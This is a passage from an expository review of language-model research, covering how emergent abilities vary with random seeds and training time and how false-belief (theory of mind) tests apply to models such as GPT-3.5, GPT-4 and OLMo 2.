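The common threshold of 2.2 is less striking because two of the four benchmarks are similar exams and the other two contain the same problems in different languages. The value applies only to the training text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used. They suspect that these benchmarks improved late because they are harder. Trouble with multiple-choice questions probably doesn't fully explain the delay, since performance on RACE, a reading test in a similar format, improved from the start.

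### The same training with different random seeds

Most comparisons of this kind use one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small transformers of each size on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. The training problems used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test problems used 40-digit numbers.

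At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that did badly. The share of successful runs grew with model size. The table shows how this can make the average score rise smoothly, using imaginary models that score 90% if they learn the skill and 0% if they don't.

| Model size | Runs that learn the skill | Average accuracy | Most common accuracy |
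|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| Medium | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| Large | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Very large | 80% | 72% | 90% |

No individual model scores near 36% or 54%. A researcher who trained one model of each size might see scores jump at any size, or fall if a small model had a lucky run and the next larger one had an unlucky run. Zhao and colleagues found that, with the same task and training data, some seeds gave a nearly straight line across sizes and others gave a sharp jump.

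The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous score, the highest loss on any token in the answer. The models also had to reach a minimum size to succeed. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and one-layer models never succeeded at any width. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs learned the skill, so a jump in a single series of models can overstate the size that an ability requires.

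Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion parameters, and randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of each. They then trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Results of the 80 copies |
|---|---|
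| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or above |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means that a model didn't produce a valid choice. The split therefore depended mainly on whether each copy had relearned the answer format, a task demand that created an apparent jump in knowledge. The 80 copies shared most of their pretrained parameters, so they can't show how much 80 separately pretrained models would differ.

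Zhao and colleagues also studied how models learn to form English questions. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, you move the main auxiliary verb: "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler but wrong rule would move the first auxiliary, "can". The researchers trained models on questions that fitted both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules give different results. Most of the six-layer models followed the English rule every time, but some followed the wrong rule every time. Three-layer models mostly followed neither rule consistently and scored around 70%. An average of 70% could therefore come from models that all apply a rule unreliably, or from a mix of models that each reliably apply one of the two rules.

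### Sudden changes in single training runs

Chance also affects when a model learns a skill. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a string that had already appeared once in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied from seed to seed.

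The researchers measured the probability of the correct token, so pass-or-fail scoring cannot have caused the jumps. The probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. But Pythia's later checkpoints are far apart, so the change may have been less abrupt than it looks.

To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the first checkpoint that succeeded and copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint seems to have had much of what it needed except attention to the right parts of the prompt. But attending to the relevant tokens is part of the ability, and the copied patterns supplied that part. The researchers also chose the heads that helped most on the same prompt they were testing, which may exaggerate the effect.

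Experiments with artificial data suggest that the change is sudden because a model must first find the relevant parts of its input. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to predict rows of coloured cells, in which each cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. The models trained for longer without progress when the rows were longer, and with 512 cells per row they made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers directed the models' attention towards the right cells, the models learned the task almost immediately.

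These results are compatible with a smooth fall in overall training loss. Baherwani and colleagues favour an explanation by Michaud and colleagues, in which a model learns many separate skills suddenly but at different times, so the average over them looks smooth. A benchmark that mixes many skills can hide sudden changes in the same way, so a smooth curve is poor evidence that each skill developed gradually.

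A single training run can mislead. With another random seed, a skill may appear at a different step, and two skills that appear close together may appear in the opposite order. If one run never learns a skill, other models of the same size may still learn it. Even several failed runs can be weak evidence that models of that size can't learn the skill. If a fifth of all runs learn it, ten runs will all miss it about 11% of the time. Researchers should show the separate runs as well as their average.

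None of these experiments covers a frontier model. The Pythia models have fewer than a billion parameters and perform simple tasks, and the larger Qwen2.5 model that Zhao and colleagues used has 1.5 billion. The 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not show

Some sudden improvements may occur because models get better at using the prompt. *Large Language Models and Emergence* describes an argument that larger models learn better from the examples in a prompt, and that they follow instructions better after post-training. The arithmetic prompts that Wei and colleagues describe contained solved examples, so a small model could have failed partly because it used them poorly.

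Park, Okawa and Lee (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied a related gap in image-generating models trained on toy data. They tracked how well the models controlled separate concepts, such as an object's colour. At certain points in training, the models suddenly became able to change a concept when the researchers altered the models' internal representations, although ordinary prompts could not yet produce the same change.

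Park and colleagues only hypothesize that other generative models also have such hidden abilities. Their method of comparing prompts with internal changes carries over to language models, and Baherwani and colleagues did something similar with attention patterns. The timing may not carry over, because researchers choose the concepts in toy images and can vary them independently, which is much harder in ordinary text.

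### Forecasting abilities by fine-tuning weaker models

Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to predict when an ability would appear in stronger models. They tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on a task, weaker models began to beat chance on it, and more fine-tuning data let still weaker models do so. The researchers described the scores with a flat line that turns upwards at a certain loss:

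score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, B is the score before that point, and A sets how steeply it rises. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers estimate the constants k, α and C by fitting the two formulas to the weaker models' results. They set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast when a model will succeed without fine-tuning.

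They tried this on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement. Their best estimates of the loss at which each ability would appear were all within 0.1 of the true value. In some cases, they could forecast this from models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear.

An error of 0.1 can correspond to a lot of compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. The forecasts were also retrospective, since stronger open models could already do all four tasks. A forecast published before anyone had trained a model that could do the task would be better evidence.

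### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

If a weak model succeeds after fine-tuning, it may have had the ability already, or it may have learned it from the new examples. Zhao and colleagues take Snell and colleagues' results to suggest that smaller models may have the capacity for a task but see too few examples of it in pretraining, which would mean they learn it during fine-tuning.

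How many examples it takes to teach a model an ability, rather than bring out one it already has, depends on how much the model has to learn. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on 300 exam questions spread over MMLU's 57 subjects, about five for each, and its score on other questions rises from 25% to 45%. The examples could hardly have taught it all the law, history and chemistry it needed. More likely, they taught it to answer in the right format. But 300 examples could teach a model the whole of a simple code that moves every letter two places along the alphabet.

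Snell and colleagues' results show no obvious boundary either, since the point at which models began to succeed kept moving as the amount of fine-tuning data grew. The smallest useful sets often had a few hundred examples. The weakest checkpoints stayed near the floor even after fine-tuning on the full data, so the examples alone were not enough, and the stronger checkpoints must have gained something relevant in pretraining. That could have been the ability itself or only a readiness to learn it quickly.

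Researchers could fine-tune a model on one part of an ability and test another to help determine whether the training taught the task or only its format. If practice on history questions improves a model's answers in chemistry, facts from the history questions cannot explain the gain. Researchers could also plot accuracy against the number of examples. A rapid rise that soon levels off would suggest that the model needed only the format, and a long, steady rise that it was learning the task. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a model can also learn a simple rule from very few examples. Fine-tuning a much earlier checkpoint on the same examples would help rule that out.

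## False-belief stories tested by several methods at once

Researchers disagree about whether language models can reason about what other people believe. They have studied the question by changing test items, following models through training and altering models' internal activations. Psychologists call the ability theory of mind, or mentalising, and often test it with a false-belief task such as this one:

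Nora puts her scarf in a drawer and leaves for work. While she is out, Tom moves the scarf to a basket. Nora comes home and wants to wear it. Where will she look?

Nora will look for the scarf in the drawer, but readers know it is in the basket, so a right answer seems to require keeping her beliefs separate from one's own. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) describes a 1983 experiment with a similar story. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did.

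A model could pass a single false-belief story by always naming the place where the object started. That shortcut fails in a true-belief version, where Nora watches Tom move the scarf and so will look in the basket. A model that always names the object's real location would pass the true-belief version but fail the false-belief one. A model therefore has to do well on both versions.

### Early successes and altered stories

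In March 2023, Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that a 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70% of 40 false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. The final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used a stricter rule, counting a task as solved only if the model correctly answered a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four. Under this rule, a newer GPT-3 model solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%.

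A model that guessed between two places would pass all eight stories less than 0.4% of the time. But like other all-or-nothing scoring, the strict rule can hide partial ability. A model with an independent 82% chance of passing each story would solve only about 20% of the tasks.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to two of Kosinski's stories. In one, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In the other, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 answered the originals correctly, giving "chocolate" a probability of 99% and "basket" 98%. Each change should have reversed the answer, but the model usually gave the original one.

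| Change to the story | Probability of the old, now wrong, answer (%) |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95 |
| Sam cannot read | 98 |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | 97 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94 |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99 |

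Ullman concludes that GPT-3.5 probably had no theory of mind. He argues that a few clear failures should outweigh many successes, just as failing to multiply 213 by 261 should outweigh a machine's correct answers from the times tables. This is a good argument against a general ability, but the failures could have other causes. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story step by step. Their results suggest that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is inside. A model that misses this inference could give the wrong answer even if it could reason about beliefs.

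Some of the altered stories are also awkwardly worded. The one about Mark ends with "They don't know what happened in the room when they were away," referring to both men. A reader might take this to mean that Mark no longer knows where the cat is. Ullman also found that adding an extra space to the transparent-bag story changed GPT-3.5's prediction of which food Sam would love eating. This is strong evidence that the model's answers are fragile, but it has little to do with how the model handles beliefs.

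Other researchers found similar failures. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shapira and colleagues, *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, in which small changes in wording made models fail questions they had answered correctly. According to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 passed a harder task, which asks what one person thinks another believes, but sometimes failed reworded versions.

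These studies don't show how people would do on the altered stories. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave false-belief stories to people and to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B. The people and the models all answered almost perfectly, even on newly written stories. The GPT models did poorly on alterations like Ullman's, but 757 people also tried the altered stories and failed on half of the alterations. A model's failure on that half is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an ability people have.

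Strachan and colleagues also showed that changing the question can reveal an ability or a bias. In one story, Lisa calls her friend Jill's curtains horrible just after Jill has bought them. GPT-4 often replied that the story did not make clear whether characters like Lisa knew the relevant fact, but it always chose correctly when asked whether they were more likely to know it or not. LLaMA2-70B had beaten people on the original question, but follow-up tests suggested that it tended to assume characters were ignorant. A similar tendency would help a model on false-belief stories and hurt it on true-belief ones.

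### Forty-one open models and the word "thinks"

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models on 192 passages that Trott and others had written for a 2023 study. The passages come from 12 stories, each in 16 versions. The versions differ in four ways:

- whether the character sees the object move
- whether the last sentence mentions a belief, as in "Nora thinks the scarf is in the", or only an action, as in "Nora goes to get the scarf from the"
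- which place the passage mentions first
- which place it mentions last

The last two variations ensure that a model cannot succeed by always choosing the place that it read about first or most recently.

After correction for the number of tests, 14 of the 41 models were sensitive to what the character had seen, meaning that they gave the starting place relatively less probability when the character had watched the move. A model could do that and still prefer the wrong place. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and guessing would give 50%. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each read one passage. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

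The word "thinks" made most models more likely to name the starting place, whether or not the character had seen the object move. Trott and colleagues suggest that this comes from ordinary usage. Speakers who know that Nora is right about where her scarf is will usually say she "knows" where it is, so "Nora thinks" hints that she may be wrong.

People showed the same bias, and its size was near the middle of the models' range, so the bias alone doesn't show that a model can't reason about beliefs. People and models differed more in how much they used what the character had seen, which affected people's answers more than those of any model.

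### Late success in training

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave the same 192 passages to checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia. They read the model's probabilities for the next word instead of asking it a question, and scored each passage as:

score = log₂(p(start)/p(end))

Here p(start) and p(end) are the probabilities the model assigns to the places where the object began and ended up. If the object moves from a drawer to a basket, and the model gives "drawer" 40% and "basket" 10%, the score is log₂ 4, or 2. A positive score is correct when the character has a false belief, and a score of zero or below is correct when the belief is true.

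| Model | Training text (tokens) | Accuracy on the false-belief task |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, up to 12 billion parameters | 0.3 trillion | Around chance throughout |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | Little improvement |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | Improved late in pretraining |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | Improved late in pretraining, and most |

Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model needs both enough parameters and enough training text. The comparison between Pythia and OLMo 2 alone cannot establish this, because the two families also trained on different text. The two larger OLMo 2 models improved late in training, which is better evidence that the amount of training mattered.

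Near the end of OLMo 2 13B's pretraining, its accuracy suddenly rose on the passages that best test mentalising, in which the character has a false belief and the last sentence doesn't mention that belief. At the same time, its accuracy fell sharply on passages in which the character has a true belief and the last sentence uses "thinks". In both cases the model was naming the starting place more often, so some of the apparent progress was a change in which answer it favoured. A curve for false-belief passages alone would not have shown this.

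Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 models, including one with 32 billion parameters, and published accuracy at the end of pretraining for each kind of passage. The table converts their figures into the share of answers that named the starting place. A perfect model would show 100% in the first and third rows and 0% in the others.

| Last sentence, and what the character saw | 1B (%) | 7B (%) | 13B (%) | 32B (%) |
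|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Goes to get", did not see the move | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| "Goes to get", saw the move | 23 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| "Thinks", did not see the move | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| "Thinks", saw the move | 25 | 31 | 81 | 65 |

With "goes to get", the 7B model almost always named the object's real location. It was right on every true-belief passage and wrong on nearly every false-belief one, so it hardly used what the character had seen. The 13B model named the starting place 44 percentage points more often when the character had missed the move, and the 32B model 58 points more often. With "thinks", these gaps shrank to 13 and 33 points, because both models named the starting place most of the time.

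The two larger models were sensitive to the character's knowledge, but the word "thinks" also strongly biased them. Their 94% and 98% accuracy on false-belief passages with "thinks" therefore greatly overstates how well they tracked beliefs. Each percentage rests on 48 passages from only 12 stories, so small differences between models mean little. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' figures average 64% for the 13B model and 73% for the 32B one, but Trott and colleagues found the 13B model more accurate. The two groups calculated word probabilities slightly differently and may not have used the same checkpoints.

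### What the models learned first

A model that reasons about beliefs should first have the simpler abilities that such reasoning depends on. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the false-belief task with BLiMP, the grammar benchmark described earlier. OLMo 2 7B reached 80% accuracy on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens and stayed there. It took at least 300 billion tokens to settle above chance on false-belief passages, and its performance kept fluctuating. The paper's main text gives different figures for the delay, 0.05% and 12.5% of the training text, but either way grammar came much earlier.

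Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that a model may need grammar before it can reason about beliefs. The order in which the two abilities appear is compatible with this, but BLiMP's short sentences may be an easier test than whole stories.

Rivière and colleagues used a closer comparison. They kept the 192 passages and replaced the last sentence with one of four about the facts of the story, which gave 768 new items. For the story about Nora, these would be:

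| Last sentence | Correct answer | Result for OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the story, the scarf was in the | drawer | Learned earlier and better than false beliefs |
| At the end of the story, the scarf was in the | basket | Learned earlier and better than false beliefs |
| The person who moved the scarf to the basket was | Tom | Learned earlier and better than false beliefs |
| The person who put the scarf in the drawer was | Nora | Usually favoured Tom |

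The answers to the questions about places are good evidence that the model followed the object. The correct place differs between questions about the same passage, so a model that always favoured one place would get many wrong. The third result is less convincing, because a model that always favoured Tom would get that question right and the fourth one wrong, which is close to what happened. The bias remained when Rivière and colleagues used the verb "put" in both questions, so the difference in verbs did not cause it.

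This failure is hard to reconcile with a coherent understanding of the story. Nora wrongly believes the scarf is in the drawer because she put it there and didn't see it being moved, yet the model often could not identify her as the person who put it there. It could still have learned where people usually look, without linking that place to what each person had done.

### Asking about the person who moved the object

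Rivière and colleagues then replaced the character's name in the last sentence with the name of the character who had moved the object. In the example, the sentence would become "Tom thinks the scarf is in the". Tom moved the scarf to the basket himself, so the right answer is always "basket", whether or not Nora saw him do it.

With "thinks", OLMo 2 13B favoured the starting place. It also gave the starting place more probability when the other character had a false belief, although that belief should have made no difference. In the researchers' statistical model, "thinks" changed the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of about 9 (3.19 on the log₂ scale), and the other character's false belief changed it by a factor of about 2.5 (1.35 on the same scale).

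This stress test is the most informative because it suggests another explanation for the successes. In the published sample passages, a character "watches" the move in the true-belief version, while in the false-belief version it happens "While David is gone". A model could learn to name the starting place whenever a story mentions an absence, without working out whose belief the question is about. It would then often answer correctly about the absent character but make the same mistake as OLMo 2 13B about the mover.

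Ullman had found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5. The model assigned the wrong place a probability of 99% when completing "Mark thinks that the cat is in the", but 54% when completing "Mark will look for the cat in the". The two models are from different developers, so the problem is less likely to be specific to OLMo 2.

Still, "Tom thinks the scarf is in the" is an odd thing to write about someone who has just put it there. Rivière and colleagues report no human results for these altered passages, and people might also hesitate over them. Replacing "thinks" with "knows" would help test whether the verb causes the mistake. If the model then gave the right place for Tom but still changed its answer according to what Nora saw, the verb alone could not explain the mistake.

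### Post-training and changes to the model's activations

Rivière and colleagues found that post-training made OLMo 2 13B markedly better on false-belief passages that mentioned only an action. Its results on passages with "thinks" hardly changed, so the bias remained. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found gains on false beliefs, mostly in smaller OLMo 2 models, but the 32B model became much worse at true beliefs.

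Kouwenhoven and colleagues also compared 17 models from several families. Training to follow instructions reduced the influence of "thinks", while further training for reasoning increased it. The result for reasoning models is tentative because only two of the families included reasoning versions. The test also scored the probability of the next word, so these models could not write out their reasoning before answering, which they had been trained to do.

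Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether the wording caused the answers by changing the activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They calculated the average difference in activations between pairs of passages that differed only in the last sentence, one with "thinks" and one with an action. They then added this average difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, as the model processed a story they had left out of the calculation.

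Adding it to passages about an action improved accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones, as if the passage had said "thinks". Subtracting it from true-belief passages with "thinks" improved accuracy. However, adding it to false-belief passages that already said "thinks" lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that the addition may have disrupted a model already near its maximum score.

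The experiment shows that something in the model's representation of the last sentence influences its answer. It doesn't isolate the meaning of "thinks", because "thinks the keys are in the" and "goes to get the keys from the" differ in other words too. Kouwenhoven and colleagues recommend testing more verbs, such as "believe" and "assume".

### How the evidence fits together

Memorised passages probably do not explain OLMo 2's results. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the model's training data and found links to web pages about the test, but not the passages themselves. They could not rule out that the model had learned the usual plot of such stories, which are common in psychology texts.

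The model learned to handle grammar and object locations before beliefs about those locations, which fits a real ability to track beliefs. But a model that learned a shortcut for the belief questions would probably show the same order. If the model had answered belief questions correctly before it could say where the object was, that would have been strong evidence against a real ability.

The errors about Tom and about who put the scarf in the drawer are harder to explain if the model keeps a separate record of what each character knows. The best-supported conclusion is that OLMo 2 13B can use information about whether a character saw an event, but does not reliably connect this to the right person. New stories could test this conclusion by avoiding the usual cues. For example, Nora might be in the room but asleep, or away but able to see the move on a camera.

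In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend testing models as researchers test animals and children, by ruling out alternative explanations one after another. They want tests of associative learning in particular. Millière and Buckner point out that the case for theory of mind in people also rests on its early emergence, its separation from general intelligence and its specificity to agents. A control for this last point could replace Nora's belief with a photograph of the scarf in the drawer, taken before Tom moved it. If a model did equally well on both versions, its success might come from tracking outdated information of any kind.

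### Doubts about the task in people and the limits of open models

The false-belief task may be a poor measure of theory of mind even in people. Rivière and colleagues cite critics who argue that it also requires other abilities, and that its results agree only weakly with other measures and with later behaviour. Some question whether theory of mind is a single ability. Researchers have raised similar arguments about tests of language models, including in Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman's *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025).

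Kouwenhoven and colleagues are more favourable to the task. They cite evidence that people get similar results when they retake it, and that scores are related to social abilities such as detecting lies. They also note that psychologists disagree about infants. Some report that children under two can pass versions of the test that don't depend on complex language, while others think that only tests using language can show an understanding of false beliefs.

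If the critics are right, a perfect score on the 192 passages would not establish that a model has theory of mind. The passages can still show whether a model responds to what a character has seen, which is the narrower claim that Rivière and colleagues make. Wrong answers are also informative, because a model that answers incorrectly about Tom has misread the story under any definition of theory of mind.

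As with other studies of open checkpoints, these results may not carry over to the strongest models. Trott and colleagues left out closed commercial models, which they expect might do better. GPT-4 already answered the standard stories almost perfectly in 2024. Newer commercial models may also have trained on Ullman's alterations. Ullman declined to publish a systematic set of variations because developers could train future models on it.
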